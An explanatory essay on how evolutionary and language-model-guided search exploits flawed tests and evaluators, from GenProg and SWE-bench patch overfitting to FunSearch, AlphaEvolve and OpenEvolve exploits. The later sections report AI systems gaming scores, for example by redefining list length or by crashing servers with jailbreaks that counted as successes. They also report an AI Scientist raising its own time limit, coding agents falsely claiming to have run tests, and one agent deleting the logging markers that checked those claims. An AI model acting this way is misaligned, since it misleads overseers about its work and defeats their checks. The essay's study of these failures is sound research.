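Le Goues herself co-wrote *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015), which measured the problem on 998 faulty versions of six small C programs from a university programming class. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and a tool called KLEE generated most of the other to exercise every branch of a model solution. GenProg evolved its patches using one suite, and the researchers then tested them on the other. A patch has overfitted if it passes the tests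 used to find it but fails others.

GenProg found a patch for 466 of the 778 programs that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. By definition, each patch passed all the tests used in the search, but the median patch passed only 75.0 per cent of the held-back tests, and the mean was 68.7 per cent. Patches were better when the search used more of the instructor's tests, and much worse when it used KLEE's tests instead. If a program originally passed fewer than three-quarters of the tests used in the search, patches tended to break more held-back tests than they fixed. Above that level, there was very little net gain.

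The students overfitted too. They could submit their work repeatedly and see how many of the instructor's tests it passed, but not what the tests were. GenProg overfitted no more than they did. The students were beginners working on programs of 13 to 24 lines, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional programmers, but it shows that overfitting can happen without blind mutation.

### How GenProg's defenders replied

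GenProg's creators had defended deletions from the start. In the 2012 journal paper, Le Goues and colleagues describe a patch to openldap, a directory server, that removes a faulty loop and limits the server to 127 kinds of data tag. They argue that nobody would lose anything, because openldap uses only about 30. They also point out that administrators often switch off a feature to stop an attack.

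The same four researchers returned to the argument in their 2025 retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*. They write that any set of tests is partial, so some program will always pass it without meeting the full requirements. Later researchers usually judge a patch by comparing it with the developer's own fix, which the four call "likely overly restrictive" because any bug can be fixed in many ways. They also recall a trial in which GenProg stopped an attack on a web server by disabling one kind of text replacement. When they replayed past requests, the proportion of replies that changed was not statistically different from zero.

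These are good reasons not to count every deletion as a failure, but they don't show that the 55 reported repairs were correct. Most of the 414 patches failed the original tests, and Qi and colleagues provided a failing test for each patch they judged wrong, so they did not reject patches merely for differing from the developer's.

*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) attributes the gap between 55 and two to different definitions of a repair, vaguely specified bugs and some subjectivity in judging patches. The point about vague bugs has some force, because 36 of the 105 were really deliberate changes to what a program did. However, only 18 bugs had a patch that passed the tests, which was the looser definition of a repair. The paper also tested a new version of GenProg on 224 bugs and judged five of its repairs correct. That is 2.2 per cent, close to the earlier 1.9 per cent (two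 out of 105). It concludes that GenProg's core idea is valid and belongs alongside other methods, because no other tool in the comparison had repaired four of the bugs.

GenProg's creators now think it matters mainly because it showed that a program could produce useful patches for real software. They had originally expected developers to review its suggestions, and a developer can reject a patch that deletes a useful feature.

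### Patches written by language models

Language models now write patches too, and developers still use tests to judge them. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in Python projects, and its 500-task subset, SWE-bench Verified. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 patches written by an agent using the older model GPT-4, which found that 12.75 per cent were wrong but passed the tests. It also cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, which found that an average of 7.8 per cent of the passing patches were wrong. Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 95 per cent were wrong. The bugs and tests differ, but that probably does not explain such a large improvement.

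In *SWE-ABS* (2026), researchers wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and studied 100 patches that passed the old tests but failed the new ones. They classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed unusual ones. The new tests were themselves flawed for 53 of the 500 tasks, where they demanded some peculiarity of the developer's own patch and so could reject a valid repair. *Decided or Open?* (2026) points out that passing extra tests does not show that a patch is right, although failing them can show that it is wrong.

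*Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed, Shinnar and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a model revises its patch to pass a test. The study used 449 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were no longer current by late 2026. For each task, one system wrote a patch and another wrote a test meant to reproduce the bug. If the patch failed the test, the model could revise either one, up to 15 times. The researchers then ran the developers' own tests, which the models had not seen.

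| Model | Stage | Patches passing the visible test | Of these, failing the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before revision | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | Before revision | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

The first figure for each model mostly reflects how weak or mistaken the visible tests were, because the system had not yet revised its patches to pass them. The rise after revision is closer to what happened in GenProg, where the search kept changing the program until the tests passed. In one case, the bug involved inconsistent quotation marks, and the revised patch called a text-replacement function three times just to pass the visible test.

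Withholding the visible test from the model during revision didn't solve the problem. Between 57 and 72 per cent of the patches that began passing that test after revision still failed the hidden tests. When Claude could see the visible test, its revisions appeared to solve seven more tasks. The real gain was four, because one of the seven had already passed the hidden tests before revision, and two other patches that had passed them failed them afterwards.

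## Robots that found valid solutions their designers thought impossible

Some evolved solutions looked like mistakes but proved valid when someone checked them. Several of the best-known cases come from MAP-Elites, which searches for candidates even in parts of its grid that the designers expect to stay empty.

### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the algorithm. The user chooses a performance measure and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, then divides each feature into ranges to form the grid.

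Features can also describe behaviour. Suppose the designer of the two-legged parcel robot still measures the distance it travels in ten seconds, but also records how much of the time each foot is on the ground. With three ranges for each foot, the grid has nine cells. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Generate a batch of random genotypes, run each one, and measure its distance and foot contact.
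2. Put each candidate in the cell that matches its foot contact. If two belong in the same cell, keep the one that went farther.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of its occupant.
4. Run the copy and find its cell. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if it beats the occupant. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until time runs out or enough cells are full.

In this invented example, the first batch fills four cells. The numbers are distances in metres.

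| | Right foot down less than a third of the time | Right foot down a third to two-thirds | Right foot down more than two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left foot down less than a third of the time | empty | empty | 0.9 |
| Left foot down a third to two-thirds | empty | 3.2 | empty |
| Left foot down more than two-thirds | empty | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The robot that travelled 0.9 metres hops on its right foot. The algorithm picks it and makes a mutated copy that hops higher, so its right foot is on the ground only half the time. The copy travels 0.7 metres, but the algorithm keeps it because the cell it belongs in is empty. Later, a mutated copy of this hopper uses its left foot too, travels 3.5 metres and replaces the 3.2-metre walker in the central cell.

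An algorithm that selected only for distance would probably have discarded the 0.7-metre hopper, and so missed the better walker that came from it. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than separate searches did. The designer can also examine many behaviours in the finished grid instead of one.

The top left cell is for robots whose feet hardly touch the ground. An empty cell could mean either that no genotype can produce that behaviour or that the search has failed to find one. If a candidate fills the cell, the behaviour is possible, at least in the simulator.

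### A map of 13,000 gaits

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014; published in *Nature* in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. The robot's controller consisted of 36 numbers that set the size and timing of its joint movements. Each number could take 21 values, so more than 10⁴⁷ controllers were possible.

Each of the grid's six dimensions recorded the proportion of time one leg touched the ground, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 25, which gave 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Performance was the distance the robot moved forward in five simulated seconds. After 40 million simulated trials, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, the map contained about 13,000 gaits. Mutation and selection made a large difference. After 20 million trials, MAP-Elites had already filled nearly 13,000 cells with gaits that averaged 0.22 metres per second,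 while random sampling had filled about 8,600 with gaits that averaged 0.06 metres per second.

When the real robot slows down, it uses this map to find another gait without diagnosing the damage. It starts by assuming that every gait will be as fast as it was in simulation. It tests the most promising one, then corrects its predictions for similar gaits. After a single test, if measurement noise is ignored, the correction is

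new prediction for gait x = simulated speed of x + k × (measured speed of the tested gait − its simulated speed)

Here k is 1 for the tested gait and falls towards 0 for gaits with less similar foot contact. If a gait reached 0.30 metres per second in simulation but only 0.05 when the robot tests it, the robot lowers its predictions for other gaits according to their k. For a similar gait with a simulated speed of 0.28 and a k of 0.8, the prediction falls to 0.08. For a very different gait with a simulated speed of 0.27 and a k of 0.1, it falls only to 0.245, so the robot tries that gait next. The robot stops when a gait it has tested reaches at least 90 per cent of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait.

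Cully and colleagues ran 40 experiments on the real robot in each condition and compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (metres per second) | Median after adaptation (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

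With these four kinds of damage, the robot typically found a new gait in 66 seconds, after eight trials. Cully and colleagues say the robot adapts in under two minutes, which is true of most runs, but the slowest 5 per cent took at least 134 seconds.

The robot also had to adapt when its surroundings changed. In LORIA's *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals" (Nature cover)*, the researchers recall that their university waxed the floor before a visit from eminent scientists. A gait they had tested many times failed on the slippery surface, and the robot found another within a few minutes.

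### Moving without using the feet

One cell in the map was for gaits in which none of the six feet touched the ground. The researchers write that they thought evolution "of course would not be able to solve the 0% case". The video of the gait in that cell showed that the robot had flipped onto its back and was crawling on its elbows with its feet in the air.

The robot starts each simulation the right way up, so its feet could touch the ground before it flips. Lehman and colleagues explain that the measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second, to capture the settled gait and not the starting position. A gait is a repeated cycle that takes time to establish, so contact during the start does not rule out a gait with zero contact. The exclusion may not have affected the result anyway, since 0.3 seconds is 6 per cent of a five-second trial, much closer to 0 than to the next value of 25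 per cent.

A more serious objection is that foot contact was used to estimate how much each leg contributed to the gait. The elbow-walker relies on its legs throughout, yet the map places it among the gaits that use them least. This could mislead a damaged robot. When Cully's robot lost a leg, some gaits in which that leg rarely touched the ground still worked. Judged by foot contact, the elbow gait would also look suitable, but it might well fail. The mistake would do little harm, because the robot tests every gait before adopting it.

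The researchers do not report trying the elbow gait on the real robot, so it is still unknown whether it would help a damaged one. The real robot measured its speed with a camera mounted on top, which gave distances that were wrong by several metres in either direction when damage made the robot flip over. Cully and colleagues therefore set any reading below zero or above two metres to zero, so the gait might have been rejected even if it worked. In simulation, the gait was a surprising but valid solution, because the team had asked for the fastest way to move without foot contact and no one has traced the result to a fault in the simulator.

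A simulated humanoid later did something similar. Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, built a grid whose two dimensions were the proportions of time that the left and right feet touched the ground. One fast jumping gait had the left foot down 30 per cent of the time and the right foot 22 per cent. Their algorithm uses reinforcement learning to estimate which changes to the controller would increase the humanoid's speed or either foot's contact with the ground. It then produces new controllers by combining those changes in different proportions, rather than relying on blind mutation.

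Dharna and colleagues describe how the gait emerged. Simulations of this kind usually end a trial when the humanoid's torso drops below a set height, to avoid spending time on a robot that has fallen over. Batra's team removed this rule to see what else might appear. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands off the ground. Each foot had close to zero contact with the ground, which the researchers had assumed was impossible.

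Dharna and colleagues call this an exploit and group it with cases in which agents took advantage of a flawed environment. That seems too harsh, since the team had deliberately removed the height limit to find out which solutions it had excluded. The same gait would be a failure for a designer who wanted an upright walker, and the height limit had enforced that requirement.

They also write that the algorithm was based on Novelty Search, which rewards new behaviour regardless of performance. Batra and colleagues say they built it on CMA-MAEGA, a quality-diversity algorithm that also takes performance into account. The difference matters because a humanoid lying still with its feet in the air would have zero foot contact too, whereas selection for speed favours humanoids that move.

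Dharna and colleagues think the resemblance between the humanoid and the elbow-walker suggests that such creativity is typical of AI agents. Two cases are weak evidence for this. Both grids also had a cell for zero foot contact, and both algorithms were designed to fill as many cells as possible, so their similar solutions are less surprising.

### Robot arms with a disabled part

Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find controllers that would make a robot arm move a small box on a table to as many different places as possible. With a working gripper, the arm learned to push the box, pick it up and even throw it into a basket.

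They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close. According to Lehman and colleagues, the natural expectation was that the arm could now only push the box clumsily. Instead, some controllers used the box to force the gripper open. The arm pushed the box towards its own base and moved the closed gripper close to it. It then swept quickly across the table and hit the box so that the fingers spread around it and held it firmly. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

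Forcing the gripper open with a blow achieved the goal of moving the box to many places, but it spoiled the follow-up experiment, which was meant to show what the arm could do without a gripper. Anyone who wanted to use the strategy would have to test it on a physical arm, because a real gripper might be too stiff to open this way or might break. Lehman and colleagues do not say whether anyone ran that test.

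In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen reported a similar result with a robot arm called OSCAR-6. They were evolving neural networks that moved the arm to a target in mid-air. Their group's arm experiments took place in simulation, according to *Robot Control*, a project page from the Neural Networks Research Group at the University of Texas at Austin. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long. When the researchers watched the arm, they found that the change had introduced a bug that completely disabled its main motor, so it could not turn directly towards distant targets.

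The arm still reached them by turning its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round towards the target. It repeated this until it arrived. Friction in the base probably made this possible. Without it, the slow and fast swings would rotate the base by equal amounts in opposite directions, and the arm would end up where it began. With enough friction, the base stays still during the slow swing but can jerk round during the fast one.

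The controllers reached the target, which was what the fitness function rewarded and the researchers wanted. But the arm had a motor that, unintentionally, did not work, so the controllers used a roundabout movement that a designer with a working motor would not need. Because the finished controllers still reached their targets, the researchers' first clue to the fault was that evolution took longer than expected.

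### Checks that a surprising result passed

In all the valid cases, the result still met the intended goal when researchers checked it. Some of these checks were much more demanding than others.

Babak Hodjat was trying out a computing platform called EC-Star on a multiplexer, a device that receives several data inputs and an address, and passes on whichever input the address specifies. The platform evolved a set of rules that seemed too small to do this correctly. Hodjat's team suspected that the rules exploited a bug in the fitness calculation, but when they tested every possible input, the rules always gave the right answer. An exhaustive test like this is easy for a small multiplexer. One with two address bits and four data inputs, for example, has only 2⁶ = 64 possible inputs.

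So few rules were enough because the platform evaluated them in a fixed order. For example, after the rule "if the address is 0, output A", the next rule can be just "output B", because the platform reaches it only when the address is not 0. The experimenters had expected such conditions to be written out, but the fixed order implied them.

In a less conclusive case, Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients, rewarding them for covering more of it and penalising them for stepping off. The organisms could sense whether they were on a nutrient and whether to turn, but not whether the trail had ended. The researchers therefore expected even the best organism to take one step too many and lose a little fitness. In one run, an organism got a perfect score. It had evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end of the trail.

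Lehman and colleagues class this as a valid solution, and it did meet the terms of the task. However, the organism stopped after a fixed number of steps, so it would presumably stop too early on a longer trail and too late on a shorter one. The counter is an elegant solution if the goal was only to follow that trail. If the goal was to follow trails in general, it resembles the networks that relied on food and poison alternating, because it relies on the trail having a fixed length.

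Other evolved designs have had to work outside a computer, including light-seeking robots that reached a lamp by spinning. In the 1990s, professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even something as simple as a table. He wrote fitness functions that rewarded separate requirements, such as a flat top, low weight and stability under a load. The system evolved several kinds of table, including one with four legs and one with a small, heavy base. Someone built one of the tables, and by 2018 it had been in use for nearly two decades.

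NASA's evolved antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of small satellites, is the best-known engineering success. Mouret and Clune cite antennas that NASA flew in space as one example of search algorithms producing better designs than human engineers. An antenna suits this approach because its performance is easy to measure. Engineers can build one and record how strongly it transmits in each direction, without relying on the simulator that scored it during evolution.

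## Language models as mutation operators, and the scoring faults they find

Most of the evolutionary algorithms described so far vary their candidates blindly, by flipping bits, adding noise to numbers or, in GenProg's case, shuffling a program's existing statements. A language model can instead read a program and write a new version of it. Two systems from Google DeepMind, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, work this way. They have produced new mathematics and also many exploits, some of which rely on knowledge of programming that blind mutation doesn't use.

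### How FunSearch found a larger cap set

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, tested FunSearch on the cap set problem. Take all the points whose *n* coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these points in which no three lie on a line. Three different points a, b and c lie on a line when

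a + b + c = 0 in every coordinate, counting modulo 3

so that 3 and 6 both count as 0. With two coordinates there are nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. With eight coordinates there are 6,561 points, and nobody knows how large a cap set can be.

The researchers wrote most of the program themselves. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the point with the highest priority that does not complete a line. FunSearch evolves only the function that gives each point its priority, starting from one that treats all points alike:

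1. A database stores the programs in separate groups, called islands. The algorithm picks an island and draws two programs from it, favouring short ones with high scores.
2. It puts both priority functions into a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, labels them version 0 and version 1, and adds the opening line of a version 2.
3. The language model writes the rest of version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the new program. It discards any program that exceeds the time or memory limit or gives an invalid output, and scores the others by the size of their cap set.
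5. The database stores the scored program, and the loop repeats.

From time to time the algorithm empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each one with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. The language model never changes, so selection affects what it writes only by changing the examples in its prompt.

After roughly a million samples from the model, FunSearch had found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. A computer can easily check the result. The line through any two points a and b contains exactly one other point, −(a + b) modulo 3, so the computer only has to confirm for each of the 130,816 pairs that this third point is not in the set. The score also measured exactly what the researchers wanted, so a high-scoring result could not be a failure as long as the evaluator worked properly.

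Reading the evolved code helped the researchers improve a related search. They noticed that a priority function treated certain groups of coordinates alike, so they restricted the search to sets with this symmetry. It then found larger sets, which gave the biggest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow.

### From one function to whole programs

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the system of the same name, the successor to FunSearch. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can edit whole files of several hundred lines in any language. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from the language model instead of millions, and each evaluation can run for hours. Users can also add advice to the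 prompt. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve's database uses islands or MAP-Elites to keep the programs varied.

Georgiev and colleagues mostly evolved programs that search for a mathematical object, instead of programs that construct one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is the quality of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little compute.

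AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems it was given and improved on it in several. One improvement was a small Kakeya set, a set of points that contains a line in every direction. The evaluator could test the construction only on particular prime numbers, so a high score did not show that it worked in general. Another Google system, Deep Think, wrote a general proof, and a third, AlphaProof, turned it into a form that a computer could check.

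### Wrong types, altered inputs and a new meaning of length

Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, gave Dharna and colleagues a list of exploits he had seen. Some programs altered their input or changed variables that the evaluator also used. Others guessed the names of functions in the available software libraries. One program found where the correct answer was stored in memory and replaced it with one that was easier to match. This resembles the GenProg candidate that deleted the files of correct answers, but it requires more than deleting a line or two of code.

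Some programs returned the wrong type of output, such as complex numbers where the evaluator was designed for real numbers. If the penalty is the square of the output, no real number can have a penalty below zero, but 3i has a penalty of −9. An evaluator that uses only the real part of the penalty would score this as an excellent result.

Others returned degenerate outputs, such as a list of identical vectors. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator might check that points are evenly spread by dividing the smallest distance between any two points by the largest, and reject the set if the result is below 0.5. If all the points coincide, the calculation is 0/0, which standard computer arithmetic records as "not a number". Testing whether that value is below 0.5 gives false, so the evaluator accepts the set.

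Georgiev and colleagues met what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve too. One cause was an evaluator that checked a condition at only some of the places where it had to hold. For instance, a problem may require a function f to be non-negative everywhere between 0 and 1, while the evaluator tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

is zero at every tested point and negative everywhere between them. A stricter test can rule this out. If f never changes faster than L per unit of x, and the tested points are h apart, then f can fall by at most Lh/2 between a tested point and any place nearer to it than to the others. The evaluator should therefore require f to be at least Lh/2 at every tested point. Here L is 10π and h is 0.1, so f would have to reach about 1.57, and it reaches only 0.

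Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who set up more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and interviewed them after three to four weeks of use. One of them reported that the system had written a new kind of list and changed the meaning of its length. The Python language allows this because its length function asks the object itself how long it is. The study does not print the program, but a few lines are enough:

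```
class Points(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000
```

An evaluator that counts the points in such a list gets 1,000, even if there are only ten. AlphaEvolve does not let candidates edit the evaluation function, but this program changes what one of the function's instructions does without editing the function itself. An evaluator can guard against this by running the candidate separately, accepting only plain numbers from it, and counting them itself.

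### A critique agent that reads the experiment first

A full AlphaEvolve experiment can take days and thousands of calls to a language model, so a flaw in the evaluator wastes a lot of time and compute if it is found late. Bäuerle and colleagues added a pre-launch test stage that uses little compute. A critique agent reads the planned experiment and suggests changes. The agent is a language model whose prompt lists patterns that led to past exploits.

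According to the study, the agent was effective at identifying common exploits before the search began. Exploits still often appeared during the search, and one participant said that many times when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The agent probably missed unfamiliar tricks because its knowledge came from faults the developers had already seen and it examined the plan before any evolved program existed. Participants usually ran a short experiment, looked at the results, repaired the evaluator and started again.

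Fixing one fault in a score can create another. In one exchange, the search had stalled because the score counted only whole hyperplanes (flat surfaces that cut through a shape) and gave no credit for getting close to a better number. The participant suggested partial scores but pointed out that a solution covering 99 per cent of the cases can be very different from a complete one. A member of the AlphaEvolve team proposed a large penalty for every case missed. Partial credit lets selection act on small improvements, as Thompson's voltage readings did, but it also lets an incomplete solution score well.

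The study does not count the exploits that the critique agent caught or missed. Bäuerle and colleagues all worked at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaEvolve, and they say there is limited evidence that many of their tools are effective. The study is decent evidence that exploits are a routine nuisance for users, but not of how well the critique agent works.

### The memory policy that forgot nothing

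*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller record of one exploit, including the line of code responsible. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores data about every token, or piece of text, in a key-value (KV) cache, which can take up as much memory as the model itself. An eviction policy is a rule for which tokens to discard to save memory. The study evolved such policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve.

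Each policy scores every token and keeps the k tokens with the highest scores. The researchers measured how well a model answered questions about a 4,096-token text after the policy had discarded 88 per cent of the tokens, leaving about 490. The model scored 95.7 with the whole cache and 95.6 with policies from two of the four evolutionary runs, so discarding most of the tokens seemed to do almost no harm.

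The researchers found this suspicious and looked at which tokens the policies kept. Both policies kept all of them. A mutation had removed five characters from the line that selects the tokens:

```
original:  return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
mutated:   return np.argpartition(scores, -k)
```

The function `argpartition` lists the positions of all the tokens, rearranged so that the k highest-scoring ones come last, and `[-k:]` takes the last k. If k is 2 and five tokens score 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, the original line keeps the tokens that scored 0.9 and 0.7. The mutated line keeps all five in a different order. The evaluator did not check whether the number of tokens each policy returned was within the limit.

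Poudel and colleagues changed the evaluator to reject as invalid any policy of this kind that does not return exactly k different tokens, instead of treating it as merely bad. They also restored the missing characters in both programs and retested them.

| Policy | First score | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cache kept | 95.7 | |
| Best policy from one run | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| Best policy from another run | 95.6 | 27.0 |
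| AdaSnapKV, designed by people | 70.6 | |
| ChunkKV, designed by people | 69.2 | |

After the repair, the better evolved policy was slightly worse than two existing methods, and the other was useless.

The second failure came in a longer run of 1,500 iterations. The researchers had put markers around the part of the program that evolution was meant to change, and the line that selects the tokens lay outside them. After 1,073 iterations, the best policy scored 90.7 on the main test and did discard tokens. At iteration 1,264, a policy that scored 95.6 replaced it. The language model had rewritten the supposedly locked function and removed the same five characters.

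The markers did not stop OpenEvolve from applying edits anywhere in the file, and its standard prompt did not mention them. Poudel and colleagues conclude that nobody had told the model that any part was off limits, although a comment in the starting program said that part of it was. They trace both failures to the same missing check on length, so the repaired check cannot have been in place during this run.

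They propose that OpenEvolve reject edits outside the markers, that the prompt explain the rule, and that the evaluator check the output. Rejecting those edits would have stopped only the second failure, because the first happened in code that evolution was allowed to change. Checking the number of tokens would have stopped both.

### Lucky scores and crashed servers

Google DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve for safety research. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted a low-compute way to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used probes, which are small classifiers that take as input the internal activity of a language model, in this case Google's Gemini, while it processes a request. AlphaEvolve started from a simple probe and generated about 2,500 alternative designs. The researchers chose one from the end of the run. It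 lowered the weighted error on new data from 3.53 to 2.53 per cent, about level with the best probes they had designed themselves.

The improvement on new data was smaller than expected from the scores during evolution. Training a probe involves randomness, so the same design can score well or badly by luck. If 2,500 designs were equally good and chance made their scores normally distributed, the top one would still score about 3.5 standard deviations above average. Kramár and colleagues reduced this effect by training each design several times from different random starting points. Averaging the scores from four trainings would halve the standard deviation due to chance.

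A clearer exploit appeared in a separate part of the project, where AlphaEvolve evolved a method for writing jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something it should refuse. In early runs it sometimes produced jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers running the model, and the evaluator counted the missing responses as successes. Kramár and colleagues reduced the problem by counting a missing response as a failure. Ofria's test had a similar gap, since it let through organisms that failed to replicate at all.

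The researchers recommend starting with a short run and tracking measurements that AlphaEvolve is not optimising. If the score rises while those measurements lag, they look for the reason before starting a larger run.

### Evaluators that are themselves models

Some goals have no simple formula, so researchers use another model as the judge. Rainbow Teaming used MAP-Elites to collect many kinds of jailbreak. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that a prompt's fitness was initially a classifier's estimate of the probability that the target model's response was unsafe.

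The search found prompts that worked on the target model, but also prompts so unlike ordinary text that the classifier labelled harmless responses to them as unsafe. As a result, the collection filled up with jailbreaks that did not work. The team replaced the classifier with a judge that compares responses instead of scoring each one, and Samvelyan says this was harder to fool, possibly because a wrongly high score can keep a bad prompt in the collection indefinitely, whereas in a comparison the prompt has to beat a genuine jailbreak. The account gives no figures for either the classifier or the judge.

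ACES, a system by Pourcel and colleagues, uses one language model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle requires. The aim is to fill a MAP-Elites grid with puzzles for as many combinations of ten skills as possible. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began to open its code with a comment that listed impressive skills, such as tree traversal, though the program below was simple and unrelated to them. The second model copied the list into its label, so the grid filled up and appeared to hold a great variety of puzzles.

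The set-up suggests that the generator named particular skills in its comments simply because the system had asked for a puzzle with those skills, although Dharna and colleagues say that it lied. Once a mislabelled puzzle was in the grid, it could serve as an example for later ones. Pourcel and colleagues solved the problem by removing the comments and showing the labelling model only the code, which was what they wanted to classify.

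In both systems the evaluator read text that the search could control. A program's description of itself may affect the score given by a model that judges text, but it does not affect a fitness function such as the size of a cap set.

### Three cases from Sakana AI

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners, uses language models to carry out machine-learning projects from the first idea to the finished paper. Its developers told Dharna and colleagues that they gave each experiment two hours. When one experiment ran out of time, the system edited its own code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it made a script start itself repeatedly until it crashed.

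In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolution to write faster programs for graphics processors. Soon after the company published the scores, outside programmers found that some of the most impressive results were not real. The company acknowledged that the system had exploited a fault in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the check for correct answers. It then strengthened the evaluator and corrected its claims.

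The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI developed with researchers at the University of British Columbia, evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. Its developers noticed that agents sometimes claimed to have run tests when they had not, and created a score to reduce this. The score relied on markers in the agent's log that showed when the agent had used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it was told not to. Without them, the score could not detect false claims, and the underlying problem remained.

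### What a language model changes

A language model can write a long, working piece of code in one step. The three-line list above has about 50 characters, not counting spaces, and 50 characters from a 95-symbol keyboard can be arranged in about 10⁹⁹ ways. Selection can't build the list gradually because an unfinished definition does not run, so blind mutation would practically never produce it. A language model has been trained on thousands of similar definitions and can write one whenever the prompt makes it likely.

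Producing the memory policy required none of this. If a program has 2,000 characters and a blind mutation deletes between one and ten in a row, there are about 20,000 possible deletions, and at least one removes the five characters that mattered. GenProg also produced its exploits by deletion. The language model may have made a careless mistake, which selection favoured because the score was so high. An exploit by a language model is therefore not in itself evidence that the model understood the evaluator.

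A language model's edits can also be conservative. Poudel and colleagues started five runs of 500 iterations from a policy that used five measurements of each token. The program gave access to the three measurements used in their best policy, but no evolved program used any of them. The model kept adjusting the original five. When the researchers rewrote the starting program to make the other measurements prominent, a run used one of them and reached a much higher score. They used a fairly small model and expect that a stronger one might do better.

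Knowledge of how people build evaluators probably matters more. Programmers tend to use the same libraries, give functions predictable names and store correct answers in obvious places. Those habits could help FunSearch programs that guessed the names of library functions, whereas a random string of letters almost never matches a real name. Novikov thought that asking a language model for code and then running it to judge it was particularly prone to exploits, and he suspected that more restricted kinds of candidate would be safer. His reason, that code offers many ways to interfere with the system that runs it, would apply to code from any source.

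Unlike a random bit flip, a language model also responds to instructions. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a certain kind of point set and got mediocre results. When they added that a much better construction was known, without describing it, AlphaEvolve quickly came close to it and later matched it. Kramár and colleagues asked for a "crazy idea" in one of their prompts, and late in the run the best programs contained comments about "Holographic Attention". Naming a forbidden shortcut in the prompt might therefore make it rarer, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers show that an instruction is a weaker safeguard than a check.

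These cases don't establish whether anything like intention is involved. The AI Scientist's longer time limit is the most suggestive, because the edit followed directly from the failure it addressed, and no long process of selection had favoured it. But many programmers also raise the time limit when a job runs out of time, so the model may only have been reproducing a common fix. A researcher could learn more by asking the same model for many programs without any selection and counting the exploits. If exploits were already common, they would come mainly from the model's training, whereas selection would be the main cause if they became common only after many generations.

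## Why selection finds unintended strategies

A strategy spreads only if it appears in the population and outscores its rivals, whether a language model or blind mutation produces the variations. Both conditions depend on the fitness landscape.

### The fitness landscape

Formally, a fitness landscape has three parts. G is the set of all possible genotypes. N(g) is the set of genotypes that one mutation can reach from the genotype g, called its neighbours. The function f gives every genotype a score. Since the evaluator scores the phenotype,

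f(g) = s(φ(g))

where φ turns a genotype into a phenotype and s turns a phenotype into a score. A genotype is a local peak if no neighbour beats it:

f(g) ≥ f(h) for every h in N(g)

The intended goal does not appear in this definition, so it has no effect on which strategies evolve.

### How many genotypes produce a strategy

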